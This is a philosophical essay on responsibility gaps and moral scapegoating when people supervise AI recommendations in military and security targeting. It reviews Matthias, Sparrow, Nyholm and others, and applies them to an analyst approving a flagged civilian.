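# Responsibility gaps and moral scapegoating when humans supervise AI decisions in security contexts

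## Responsibility and supervision: the basic concepts

Armed forces, police forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out people, vehicles and network traffic for attention. A system may recommend a strike, an arrest or a search, and often a person reviews the recommendation before anyone acts on it. That person is the supervisor, someone who must approve an AI system's output or who can stop or correct it. A wrong output that leads to harm raises two opposite worries. Some philosophers fear a responsibility gap, in which a harm seems to call for blame but it would be unjust to blame anyone. Other writers fear moral scapegoating, in which people blame the supervisor more than he or she deserves, because they want someone to blame or because they gain by it. Both worries depend on the meaning of "responsible", which has several senses.

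### Kinds of responsibility

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain who loses his ship to distinguish the meanings of "responsibility". Karin Boxer analyses the story in Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. Most later lists of these meanings derive from Hart's. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook on AI, gives a plainer example. A scientist carries a glass tube of poison through a laboratory. A fly gets into her eye, she stumbles, the tube breaks and several colleagues die. She caused the deaths, but few people would think she deserves blame for them. She would deserve blame if she had dropped the tube on purpose. Her job also gave her a duty, whether or not an accident happened, to check the tube for cracks and make sure the room was sealed.

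The chapter stops there, but its example can be extended. Investigators will want to know what happened, and the scientist owes them an explanation, even if it clears her. In many countries, employers must by law compensate the families of workers killed on the job, whether or not anyone was at fault. So there are five separate matters: causing a harm, deserving blame for it, having had a duty to prevent it, owing an explanation, and being legally liable.

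Causal responsibility is the easiest kind to establish, but it settles the least about who deserves blame. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) require only that a person be a cause of the harm, not the main one. On their test, an act is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that were together enough to produce the result. Many people cause an AI-assisted strike by that test, from the engineer who chose the training data to the officer who gave the order. Porter and colleagues mention that an NHS England guide on patient safety advises investigators to avoid the word "cause" because readers hear blame in it. They think this worry is overdone, since causing a harm is only one of the conditions for deserving blame.

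Philosophers mostly use "moral responsibility" to mean being a fitting target of praise or blame for an outcome. In everyday speech, the phrase can also mean an obligation, as in the claim that a rich country has a moral responsibility to help a poor one. Matthew Talbert separates the two senses in *Moral Responsibility*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The distinction matters for supervisors because "the analyst was responsible for checking" and "the analyst is responsible for the death" are different claims. The first describes a duty that came with a post. Porter and colleagues propose four tests for whether such a duty is reasonable: it should be clear, suit the context, be achievable for the person with the support available, and not conflict with the person's other duties. Their example of a duty that fails is expecting someone in an autonomous vehicle to take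 over the controls instantly.

"Accountability" causes confusion in this literature because it has two meanings. Porter and colleagues, following the philosopher Gary Watson, use it to mean deserving blame. In government and administration it means the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to someone entitled to ask, a duty that a person can have without deserving any blame. This second sense is more useful for discussing soldiers, police officers and ministers.

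Liability is the legal duty to bear punishment or pay compensation. For most crimes, common-law courts must find both a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind, such as intention, recklessness or knowledge. Negligence, the usual route to compensation, requires that the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm of a kind the duty covered. Some liability requires no moral fault. A manufacturer may have to pay for a defective product however careful it was, and an employer may have to pay for a wrong that an employee committed. Porter and colleagues list causing the harm as a necessary condition of liability, but the employer's case fits that condition awkwardly because the employee alone may have caused the harm.

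Only some kinds of responsibility apply to an AI system. It can cause harm and have tasks, but Porter and colleagues hold that it can have no moral duties and deserve no blame, because it cannot choose to act otherwise than it does, and no legal system treats it as a person who could be liable. They mark a machine's "decisions" and "actions" with a star to distinguish them from a human's.

### Control, knowledge and excuses

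Most philosophers accept two conditions for deserving blame. The control condition requires that the person could have affected the outcome. The knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, what they were doing and what might result. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, traces both conditions through Hart back to Aristotle.

In practice, it is often easy to tell whether someone had control. A person who acts under duress, or whose brakes fail, lacks it. But philosophers disagree over whether control requires a real alternative. In 1969, Harry Frankfurt imagined a man, Jones, who does something for his own reasons. Unknown to Jones, another man, Black, would have made him do it if he had wavered. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he still seems responsible. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza concluded that responsibility depends on whether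 the action came from the person's own capacity to respond to reasons. Critics reply that Frankfurt either assumes what he set out to prove or leaves Jones some alternative. If Frankfurt is right, a supervisor could deserve blame for approving a decision even if a superior would have overruled a refusal.

The knowledge condition has more parts. Fernando Rudy-Hiller's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) illustrates them with an example. John presses a button on a gym wall, which starts a treadmill, and Mary, who was standing on it, falls and breaks her arm. For John to be blameworthy, it seems he must have been aware of four things: what he was doing (he may have mistaken the button for a light switch), what made it wrong, what might result, and that he could have done something else. Some philosophers dispute the last requirement.

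Philosophers disagree about how precisely a person must foresee the consequences of an action to be responsible for them. Some require that John foresaw an injury of just the kind that happened, while others require only that he foresaw that somebody might get hurt. The disagreement matters for supervision because a supervisor may have only the more general kind of knowledge. She may know that a system sometimes flags the wrong people but have no reason to doubt the flag on the screen.

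Ignorance does not always excuse a person. Suppose that John had thrown away the gym's instruction booklet unread and ignored a warning sign above the button. Most philosophers would say that his ignorance is his own fault and does not fully excuse him. Michael Zimmerman and others argue that John deserves blame for discarding the booklet only if he knew at the time that he was doing wrong. If he did not know, his blame must rest on an earlier failing that he did know was wrong, and so on. On their view, many ordinary cases contain no such failing, so nobody deserves blame. Their opponents cite cases such as a babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and feeds her the wrong food. The babysitter seems blameworthy even though she did not think of the allergy at the time. Porter and colleagues adopt a milder test, also closer to the law, of whether the person could reasonably have foreseen the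 consequences.

Someone accused of a harm may also admit causing it and offer a defence. John Gardner, in *Justification, Excuse, and Mitigation in Criminal Law*, describes this as granting the accusation and then asking to explain. J. L. Austin (1956) drew the classic distinction between two such defences. With a justification, we accept responsibility but deny that the act was bad. With an excuse, we admit that the act was bad but accept only part of the responsibility, or none. A man who drops a tea-tray has a justification if he did it to create a distraction when a quarrel was about to break out, and an excuse if a wasp startled him.

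Theorists disagree over whether a person who acts on a reasonable but false belief is justified or only excused. Marcia Baron's *Justifications and Excuses* (2004) gives this case particular attention. The distinction matters when people kill based on intelligence. A soldier who shoots a civilian on good but misleading evidence did nothing wrong if he was justified, but if he was only excused, he did wrong, and it would make sense for him to apologise to the family even though nobody should blame him.

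### Forms of supervision

How much a supervisor knows and controls depends first on how the supervision is set up. Specialists describe the human as "in the loop", "on the loop" or "out of the loop", and the practical difference is what happens if the person does nothing.

In the first arrangement, the system acts on an output only if a person approves it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a soldier far from the battlefield who gives a drone a description of a suspect. The drone searches the area and reports a match, and the soldier reviews the result and orders it to fire. Because of a manufacturing defect, however, the drone has found the wrong person. The soldier made the decision, but relied on information from the drone. The chapter guesses, without survey data, that most people would hold the soldier responsible, though less so than if he had used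 a pistol.

In the second arrangement, the system proceeds unless the person intervenes, so the supervisor has to notice a mistake before the system acts on it. Defences against incoming rockets and mortar shells can work this way, because the seconds available leave no time for separate approval. In the third arrangement, people design the system and switch it on, but once it is running it has no supervisor who can approve or stop an individual action. The usual example is the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, which, according to a cautiously worded account by a United Nations panel of experts, may have hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya without any data link to an operator.

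A second distinction, independent of these arrangements, is between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons. A decision-support system is software that ranks, flags or recommends while a person formally decides. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. A weapon can be autonomous in this sense even if somebody is watching and ready to stop it, because it will fire if that person does nothing. A decision-support system influences events only through the people who read its output, so there is always a human decision to point to, however little time or thought went into it.

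### One recommendation through a targeting process

Militaries call the sequence from finding a target to striking it the "kill chain". *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, published by Airwars, an organisation that records civilian harm in war, illustrates one such sequence in six stages. The account is fictional and simplified, but Airwars says advanced militaries already use the technology in it, including in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. It contains no error rates, but it clearly shows where people enter the process and what information they have.

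In the first stage, algorithms scan satellite images for anything unusual and in one month flag twelve sites as potential targets. One is a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. In the second stage, the military begins surveillance by drawing an electronic boundary around the building and tracking every phone that crosses it, dozens a day. The system intercepts and translates a text message from one phone. The analyst on shift cannot read the dialect and the duty translator is away. The translation contains the words "launching soon", which triggers an emergency protocol.

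In the third stage, intelligence and identification, the decision-support system matches the phone to a 30-year-old man whom Airwars calls Christo. A second program has scored every resident from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the enemy army, and it classes anyone who scores seven or above as a member. Christo scores seven. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence against Christo: machine-translated social media posts, six calls to enemy soldiers in two weeks, online contacts who are enemy soldiers (about 30 per cent of his contacts on Facebook), and three sightings near an enemy base. Airwars says the deadline raises the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. The analyst skips part of the file and confirms the score. The system writes a report, and the unit's command quickly signs off and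 sends a surveillance drone.

The analyst's task was to decide whether Christo posed an imminent threat. The score measures how much he resembles a member of the enemy army, so even a correct seven would not settle whether he posed that threat. Before the analyst saw anything, other people had already chosen where to draw the boundary, which data to feed into the score, where to set the threshold and how many minutes to allow.

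The fourth stage is target selection. Three trucks arrive, and four people load them with what the drone's software labels as large boxes or crates. The software classifies the four as men of military age from their size and gait. The analyst concludes that the cargo is probably connected with recent attacks, and an urgent recommendation to strike follows. The fifth stage is the strike. In the sixth, post-strike assessment, analysts compare images from before and after to judge what the weapon hit and whom it killed. If the dead were civilians, this can be discovered only at this last stage or from outside the military, through relatives, journalists or organisations such as Airwars.

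### The analyst's case

The later arguments refer to an invented case that is simpler than Christo's. An analyst in a targeting cell, the small team that prepares and checks targets, uses a decision-support system that flags people as likely combatants. The system flags a man, the analyst approves him as a combatant, and a strike kills the man, who was a civilian. A vendor built and sold the system, a ministry bought it and wrote the rules for its use, and a commander put it to use in the cell. The case leaves open how long the analyst had, what the screen showed, and what the vendor, the commander or the ministry had disclosed about the system's mistakes.

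## The argument that no one is responsible

The idea of a responsibility gap comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which begins with the ordinary way of dividing responsibility for machines. The manufacturer tells the operator in a manual what the machine will do. If the machine behaves as described, the operator is responsible for the results, and if it does not, the manufacturer is. Someone who burns his house down with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. Matthias thinks this division is fair because it assigns responsibility according to control. The manual lets the operator predict what the machine will do, and therefore control it.

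Matthias argues that sometimes nobody has enough control over a machine to be responsible for what it does. He imagines a NASA technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. During a sandstorm, the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost through taxes or insurance. In his second example, the vehicle steers itself and learns by storing images of the ground it has crossed and a record of how hard each stretch was to cross. It also falls into a hole. The technician gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the vehicle relied on information it gathered on Mars, long after she finished her work. Matthias believes such cases are becoming more common and calls them the responsibility gap.

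He explains the loss of control by comparing ways of programming. A programmer writes every line of a conventional program and can find a mistake by reading it. A neural network learns from examples by adjusting the strength of many internal connections. Nobody can read what it has learned, so its maker has to test it. In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error, often while in use. Its behaviour keeps changing, so old tests go out of date, and mistakes are part of how it learns. A bank of lifts that learns this way might leave an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, even if its maker can prove that waiting times will fall in the long run.

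The maker of the lifts does know how often they fail. Matthias dismisses this knowledge too quickly, in a footnote, because a statistic is no guarantee against errors. If foreseeing that somebody might get hurt is enough knowledge for responsibility, as some philosophers say of John and the treadmill, then anyone who sells or uses a system with a known error rate has that knowledge, and much of the gap disappears.

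Matthias did not think society could give up learning machines, so he called for changes in moral practice and law. In *From coder to creator* (Matthias, 2009), he proposed five criteria for a purely legal kind of responsibility. By 2023 his emphasis had shifted to corporate power. According to The Irish Times (2023), he thought closing the responsibility gap meant tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

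### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes a similar argument about war. He imagines an AI-directed aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The system made no targeting error and had clear orders. It attacked for a reason, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or because it meant to frighten other soldiers. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asks whom a court should try when an AI system does it.

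Sparrow's argument depends on the machine having something like beliefs, desires and values, which it can revise in the light of experience. He does not claim that any existing weapon has these capacities. But if one did, its actions would come from its own ends, and Sparrow holds that nobody else is responsible for an action that comes from an agent's own ends. He excludes "fire and forget" missiles, which in his view raise no new ethical question.

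The reasoning that Matthias and Sparrow share takes up the first five steps below, and Sparrow adds the last two.

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if he or she had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. The people who built a sufficiently autonomous machine could neither control nor foresee what it did.
3. The people who put the machine to use could not do so either.
4. The machine itself cannot deserve blame.
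5. Therefore, some harms seem to call for blame although nobody deserves it.
6. It is permissible to use a kind of weapon in war only if someone is normally responsible for the deaths it causes.
7. Therefore, it is wrong to use sufficiently autonomous weapons.

*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) reduces what versions of the argument share to two premises: self-learning systems cannot be morally responsible for what they do, and in some situations no human can justly be held responsible either. The longer version is more useful here because programmers and commanders have different excuses.

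### The programmer, the commander and the machine

Sparrow agrees that a negligent programmer deserves blame, but a careful one has two possible excuses. She may have warned buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case the people who send it into battle anyway take on the responsibility. Or the weapon may have learned to make choices that she neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming her would then be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care. Only the second excuse supports the argument for a gap. A warning just moves the responsibility to the buyer, which leaves no gap unless the buyer also has an excuse.

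Sparrow reports that armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do with artillery. An officer who orders shelling accepts the risk that some shells will miss, and is responsible for any resulting deaths. Sparrow accepts this comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But the makers of "smart" weapons advertise them as more reliable than "dumb" ones, so he thinks autonomy must involve more than unpredictability. An autonomous weapon chooses its own targets, and the officer's orders influence that choice but don't determine it. The more autonomous the weapon, the less fair it is to blame the officer, until at some point it is not fair at all.

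This is the weakest step in the argument. Sparrow does not say where the point lies, and he admits that the sense in which the machine "could" attack the wrong target remains "somewhat mysterious". An officer who knows that a weapon might decide to kill prisoners, and launches it anyway, seems to take much the same kind of risk as the artillery officer. Philosophers who deny the gap often treat autonomous weapons like any other tool.

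That leaves the machine, but Sparrow argues that we can hold something responsible only if we can imagine punishing it. We could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but this would be punishment only if the robot suffered and we could pity it, and feel that we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. A robot like that would be a moral person, and its death in battle would be as serious as a soldier's, which would defeat the purpose of sending it. Sparrow does not believe that machines will ever meet this standard. Porter and colleagues reach the same conclusion about responsibility without his theory of punishment, by arguing that a machine cannot choose to act otherwise. The public may disagree. Kneer and Christen cite several studies in which people were quite willing to blame robots.

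Sparrow uses child soldiers to explain how a machine could be autonomous enough to excuse its commander but not autonomous enough to deserve blame. Child soldiers make their own decisions, so their officers do not fully control them, but the children do not understand the moral significance of killing well enough to deserve punishment. He writes that nobody was responsible when child armies in Angola and Liberia killed civilians. This is hard to accept, because adults who arm children and send them into battle seem blameworthy for what follows, even if they do not control each shot. If they are, the comparison counts against Sparrow's view that the machine's commander is not responsible.

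### From the gap to the wrongness of the weapon

Sparrow needs the sixth step to get from a responsibility gap to the conclusion that a weapon is wrong to use. He presents this step as a requirement of *jus in bello*, the part of just war theory that deals with how people may fight. He gives two kinds of reason for it. One is respect: if nobody takes responsibility for killing enemies, we treat them "like vermin", and their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. The other is practical: if courts cannot identify anyone responsible for war crimes, they cannot prosecute those crimes, and armies will behave worse.

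Sparrow accepts that nobody is responsible for some accidents. He objects to weapons whose nature makes it *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible. He thinks this is also part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines, because the person who lays a mine doesn't decide who it will kill.

An army could try to meet the requirement by declaring the commanding officer responsible for whatever the weapon does. Sparrow replies that this would punish officers for things they could not control. He concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they may kill or to the officer. The unfairness to the officer is moral scapegoating, although Sparrow does not use the term. John Danaher later called the underlying mismatch, where people want someone punished but nobody deserves it, a "retribution gap".

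### Two reports from Ukraine

Two reports published in 2026 describe drones that attacked without a communications link to a human. In the first, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who founded a Ukrainian drone company, told *New Scientist* in June about a test two years earlier near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. He said a Ukrainian unit launched ten small drones, which flew three to five kilometres and then entered what he called "Terminator mode", in which onboard software searched for targets and attacked them. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." The Ukrainian unit could not watch or intervene.

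The evidence for this is thin. According to HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο*, Kokhanovskyy did not oversee the test, and there is no recording of the strikes. The unit later sent piloted drones to the area and inferred from what they showed that the autonomous drones had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. Kokhanovskyy also supplied the technology, so he is not an impartial source. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the story as unconfirmed. Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, a Ukrainian report, describes the deaths as confirmed, but it relies on the same inspection by piloted drones. It adds that Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, which Kokhanovskyy gave as the reason nobody had used the technology on a large scale.

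The second report has better support. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. According to a *New York Times* investigation relayed in The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, Ukrainian specialists examined the wreckage and found a small Nvidia computer, which the company recognised from photographs, and code that showed what kinds of object the drone was meant to attack. Proto Thema's *Πόλεμος στην Ουκρανία* adds that the drone had cameras but no antenna, and that neither it nor the five or so drones flying with it emitted radio signals. This physical evidence is much stronger than one man's recollection, although the people who examined it belong to one side of the war.

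The headline of Ruberry (2026), *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, makes a stronger claim than The Insider's account. In that account, people chose the petrol station, and the drone selected its target, reportedly a propane tank, only in the last part of the flight. It then failed to get round a nearby building and exploded.

Neither report describes a case as hard as Sparrow's. The unit in the first knew that its drones would attack whatever they recognised in the area, and the Russians in the second sent an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city. Both are like the artillery officer, whom Sparrow agrees we can hold responsible. Neither case shows the kind of learning that worried Matthias either, because, as Ayeza Areej points out in *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* (Homeland Security Newswire), neither involved a weapon that adapted to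 data from the battlefield.

### Four kinds of gap

Matthias and Sparrow are mainly concerned with gaps in blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) calls this the culpability gap and describes three others. Most of its examples are not military, but the gaps can also arise in the case of the analyst who approved a civilian as a combatant. If the vendor tested the system honestly, the ministry wrote sensible rules, the commander followed them and the analyst checked the flag with care, each has a good excuse for the man's death, which leaves a culpability gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can regularly avoid blame will have less reason to take care.

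A moral accountability gap arises when people cannot explain their decisions to one another. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who cannot tell a patient why an AI system made a diagnosis. The analyst would be in the same position if a colleague asked why she took the man for a combatant and she could only say that the system had flagged him.

In a public accountability gap, officials cannot explain a decision to a body entitled to question them. Suppose a parliamentary committee asks the ministry why the system flagged the man. The ministry refers the committee to the vendor, and the vendor replies that its software is a trade secret. Virginia Eubanks found something similar in American welfare offices, where private contractors could not or would not explain their systems' mistakes.

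The fourth gap, in active responsibility, concerns duties to prevent harm. People may not recognise these duties, or may be unable or unwilling to fulfil them. Here Santoni de Sio and Mecacci do give a military example. Soldiers know they must use a new AI weapon lawfully, but use it unlawfully because they lack training or cannot resist pressure from their superiors.

Only the culpability gap is a responsibility gap in the strict sense. The others can exist even when somebody clearly deserves blame. For example, a vendor that hides a known defect is to blame for the result, but it also prevents the committee from getting its explanation.

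### What causes a gap

Matthias's argument relies mainly on machines that learn while in use. It applies less to many current systems because, as Areej notes in Homeland Security Newswire, most AI systems learn from a fixed set of data and do not change after that. Developers can test such a system in advance and tell buyers how often it fails.

A neural network remains opaque even after it stops learning, because nobody can read through it and find why it flagged a particular man. A vendor that could explain its software but refuses to leaves the supervisor equally uninformed. Opacity limits what she knows, though not always enough to excuse her. She may not know why the system flagged the man, but she can still compare the flag with any other evidence she has.

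Speed, by contrast, mainly reduces control. Matthias thought humans could not supervise a machine that handles too many variables too quickly, such as the control system of a nuclear power plant. Sparrow expected that air combat would soon require faster decisions than a human can make, and that armies would then remove the human. Militaries already work very fast with human approval. During the American campaign against Iran in early 2026, US Central Command claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, with help from AI. Judging a supervisor requires knowing how long they spent on each target, which that figure does not show.

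The last cause, which political theorists call the "problem of many hands", is older than AI. So many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to blame any one of them. Dennis Thompson and Mark Bovens developed the idea in work on government and large organisations. In the analyst's case, one agency might record a phone number wrongly, another might pass it on without checking, an engineer might set the threshold for a flag slightly too low, and the commander might shorten the time for review. Each mistake is small, but together they kill a man. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that AI makes the problem worse because data passes between more organisations. Unlike Sparrow's case, the problem does not require a learning machine, and the organisation may deserve blame even if no single member does.

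### When a person approves the output

Matthias rejected the idea that a human expert could solve the problem by checking every output. His example was a system that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas that have no senior pathologist. If an expert were available to check every result, he argued, nobody would need the machine. His argument does not fully apply to the analyst, because her system exists to help people who are already there. But if she had time to investigate every flag from scratch, the system would save her little work, so its usefulness depends on her trusting it to some extent.

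Sparrow took approval more seriously. He agreed that it would avoid his problem in the short to medium term, although he expected military competition to end the practice. He also thought a version of the problem would remain. For example, a fighter pilot may rely on a computer that interprets radar signals and marks other aircraft as friend or foe. Sparrow did not say whether the pilot is responsible if the computer is wrong and the pilot shoots down a friendly aircraft.

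Human approval changes the third premise, that the people who use the machine can neither control nor foresee what it does. The analyst could have refused to approve the man as a combatant, and the software could not have ordered the strike without her approval. Parents have no such veto over their grown children. If control means being able to prevent the outcome, the analyst had control. An argument that she is blameless must therefore rely mainly on the claim that she did not know the flag was wrong and could not reasonably have found out.

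Whether she could have found the mistake depends on her circumstances, so no general fact about learning machines can settle it. She probably could have found it with an hour, the original intelligence and an honest account of the system's error rate, but probably not if, like the analyst in Airwars' example, she had three minutes and a machine-translated file. She may also have been under so much pressure to approve that she could not in practice use her veto, which would again raise doubt about whether she had control.

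Even if the analyst has an excuse, there may be no gap. If three minutes was too short, whoever set the limit is to blame, because they controlled it and could have foreseen the result. If the vendor hid the error rate, the vendor is to blame. Nobody deserves blame only if all of these people have good excuses at once. That can happen, but the nature of the machine does not guarantee it, so Sparrow's conclusion that the weapon is wrong to use does not follow. But his concern for the commanding officer applies equally to the analyst. Her name is on the approval, and a ministry that wants someone to blame can point to it whether or not she could have known that the man was a civilian.

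## Objections to the responsibility gap

Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap because they think someone is always responsible for what a machine does. Others accept that gaps can occur but doubt that they give us a reason to avoid the technology. A few think the real problem is something else, such as too much risk or too many responsible people. Most of this work concerns weapons that choose their own targets, so it may not apply directly to a supervisor who approves an AI's recommendations.

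Two versions of the analyst's case help compare the objections. In the *hidden fault* case, the vendor, the ministry, the commander and the analyst all took proper care. They knew the system sometimes flagged the wrong people, but it flagged this man because of a fault that no reasonable test would have revealed. In the *three-minute* case, the analyst followed the ministry's procedure fully, but it gave her three minutes for each flag and no other evidence to check it against.

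### Control over the risk

Johannes Himmelreich rejects the premise that a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon has no control over whether it does harm. *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (Oimann and Tollon, 2025) summarises his view as being that a commander who does not control a particular harm still controls the risk of it. For Himmelreich, it is enough for control that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would happen if the commander gave a certain order and would not happen if he didn't. This rules out flukes. Suppose a weapon kills a civilian on one mission, although the same order would usually have harmed nobody. The commander did not control that death, but he puts civilians at risk every time he launches the weapon, and he can avoid doing so by not launching it.

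A commander who controls the risk of a death is not necessarily responsible for the death. Himmelreich discusses a killer who leaves it to chance which of two people dies, and who is responsible even if he hoped it would be the other. But that killer meant somebody to die, whereas a commander may launch a weapon hoping that it will harm no civilians. It also seems unfair to blame one commander more than another if both took the same risk with the same care and only one had the bad luck to kill a civilian. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin made this objection to blaming individual users of automated cars for crashes. They proposed that all users share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance. That would compensate the victims, but Sparrow wanted someone to be responsible for the death, and it would not achieve that.

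In the hidden fault case, Himmelreich can say that the commander meets the control condition, but he leaves aside the knowledge condition. If the risk was worth taking, it is hard to say what the commander did wrong. Himmelreich also limits his claim to people who can choose between an option that risks harm and one that does not. The commander roughly has that choice, because he can keep the system out of the cell. The analyst does not, because refusing a flag may leave a real combatant free to kill someone. In the three-minute case, she could prevent this man's death, but she had no say in how the cell used the system. Himmelreich's argument therefore applies better to the commander and the ministry than to her.

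### People as senior partners

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking what kind of agent a machine is. He points out that a machine's unpredictability alone does not excuse the person using it, since someone who chooses to use dangerous equipment that runs on a randomising algorithm is responsible for the harm it does. A machine would have to act independently to create a responsibility gap, and Nyholm denies that current cars and weapons do so.

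Nyholm compares self-driving cars and military robots to small children. Like a child, a self-driving car pursues goals, responds to its surroundings, follows rules and has a supervisor who can stop it. Unlike a responsible adult, neither can defend its actions against criticism. A child who plays with its toys is acting on its own, even if its parents are watching. But if a parent tells the child to rake leaves and checks the work, the two are working together, even if the child does most of the raking. Nyholm thinks a military robot is like the child with the rake, because officers set its goals and can stop using it. If an adult and a child rob a bank on the adult's initiative, we blame the adult, even if the child holds the gun. He argues that we should likewise hold people responsible for what they do with robots. There might be a responsibility gap if a robot appeared on the battlefield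 out of nowhere, or if people completely lost control of one.

In the hidden fault case, Nyholm's argument helps to identify which people should answer for the death, but it does not show that any of them did wrong. The bank robbery is an easier case because robbing a bank is wrong from the start, so the adult deserves blame. But if the rake breaks and injures a passer-by, the parent may be the right person to ask about it without deserving any blame.

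Nyholm thinks the harder question is which of the people involved is most responsible. He contrasts two accidents from 2016. When a Google self-driving car hit a bus in California, Google accepted some of the responsibility. When a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck that its sensors had missed, killing the man in the Tesla, the company said that the customer was "always in control and responsible". Nyholm suggests that the person in the car is responsible if they are supervising it and would take over when necessary, and that the maker is responsible if it monitors the car and keeps updating it.

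Nyholm's first answer is too quick because it assumes the person would notice the danger in time. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argued that crashes would be so rare that expecting constant attention would be unfair. The analyst in the three-minute case has a similar complaint, because her power to stop a strike is of little use if she cannot recognise a bad flag. Nyholm gives a better answer when he asks who can stop the machine, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it, and who understands at least roughly how it works. The analyst can stop the strike, but the system serves the commander's goals and the vendor understands it best, so she is only one of several answers to his questions.

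Sebastian Köhler objects that machines can be supervised without being able to collaborate. He would treat them as instruments, like police dogs or racehorses. A handler who neglects precautions is responsible if the dog bites a bystander. If the handler took every precaution, the bite was an accident and nobody is responsible. Köhler would therefore blame nobody in the hidden fault case. In the three-minute case, his view implies that whoever wrote a procedure without proper precautions is responsible. The analyst would be responsible only if she should have recognised that the procedure was dangerous.

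### Someone in the chain

Köhler took a stricter line in earlier work with Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer, arguing that we can always hold someone responsible because someone always risked the harm or contributed at least slightly to causing it. Susanne Burri also doubts that there is a gap. According to *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (Champagne, 2025), she dismisses the suggestion that robots could become autonomous. A weapon that is not autonomous is just a tool, and responsibility for its use belongs to people.

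A defender of the gap can reply that finding someone to blame for something is not enough. A vendor's responsibility for sound design does not settle who is responsible for this man's death, just as a rifle manufacturer's responsibility for the rifle's safety does not settle who is responsible for a particular shot. A small causal contribution is not enough for blame either, since everyone in the hidden fault case made one and none of them did anything wrong. Risking harm is a better standard, but we would again have to ask whether the risk was reasonable.

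Treating the machine as a tool does not rule out harm that is nobody's fault either. A candle can explode because of a flaw its maker could not have found. But Burri's position is hard to reject for decision-support systems, which have no effect until somebody acts on their output. The three-minute case then raises the same questions as a case involving any other unreliable tool: who knew how unreliable it was, who chose it, and who decided that people should use it in a hurry.

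### Responsibility as a practice

Daniel Tigard denies the gap because he understands responsibility differently. Oimann and Tollon trace his view to P. F. Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment" (1962). Strawson held that to be responsible is to be someone towards whom people feel resentment, gratitude and similar attitudes under certain conditions. Earlier philosophers usually started from facts about the person, such as whether she could have done otherwise, which they thought determined whether she was responsible and therefore whether it was right to blame her. Tigard emphasises that our practices of holding others responsible are varied and can change. For example, we can demand an explanation from someone without blaming them. He even thinks we can impose sanctions on a machine, by restricting what it may do or rewriting its code.

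An explanation or a software update would be a sensible response to the hidden fault, but neither would establish who deserves blame, which is what Matthias and Sparrow were asking.

Another difficulty matters more for supervisors. If people's reactions decided who is responsible, a public that blamed the analyst in the three-minute case would make her responsible, and moral scapegoating would be impossible. Oimann and Tollon raise the same problem with young children, who would not become responsible just because most people began to blame them. Strawson's followers usually answer that blame must also be fitting. This answer is reasonable, but it narrows their disagreement with everyone else, because to explain why blaming the analyst would not be fitting, they would have to mention her three-minute limit and lack of other evidence, which are facts about her control and knowledge.

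### Failure rates fixed in advance

Other philosophers accept that nobody may be responsible for some deaths, but do not think this makes the weapon wrong to use. Simpson and Müller (2016) note in *Just War and Robots’ Killings* that earlier defenders of autonomous weapons argued from the weapons' overall consequences. They instead share Sparrow's starting point in just war theory, which does not let a lower total of deaths simply outweigh each person's rights. But they think the decisive question is whether the weapon distributes risk fairly, not whether somebody is responsible for what it does.

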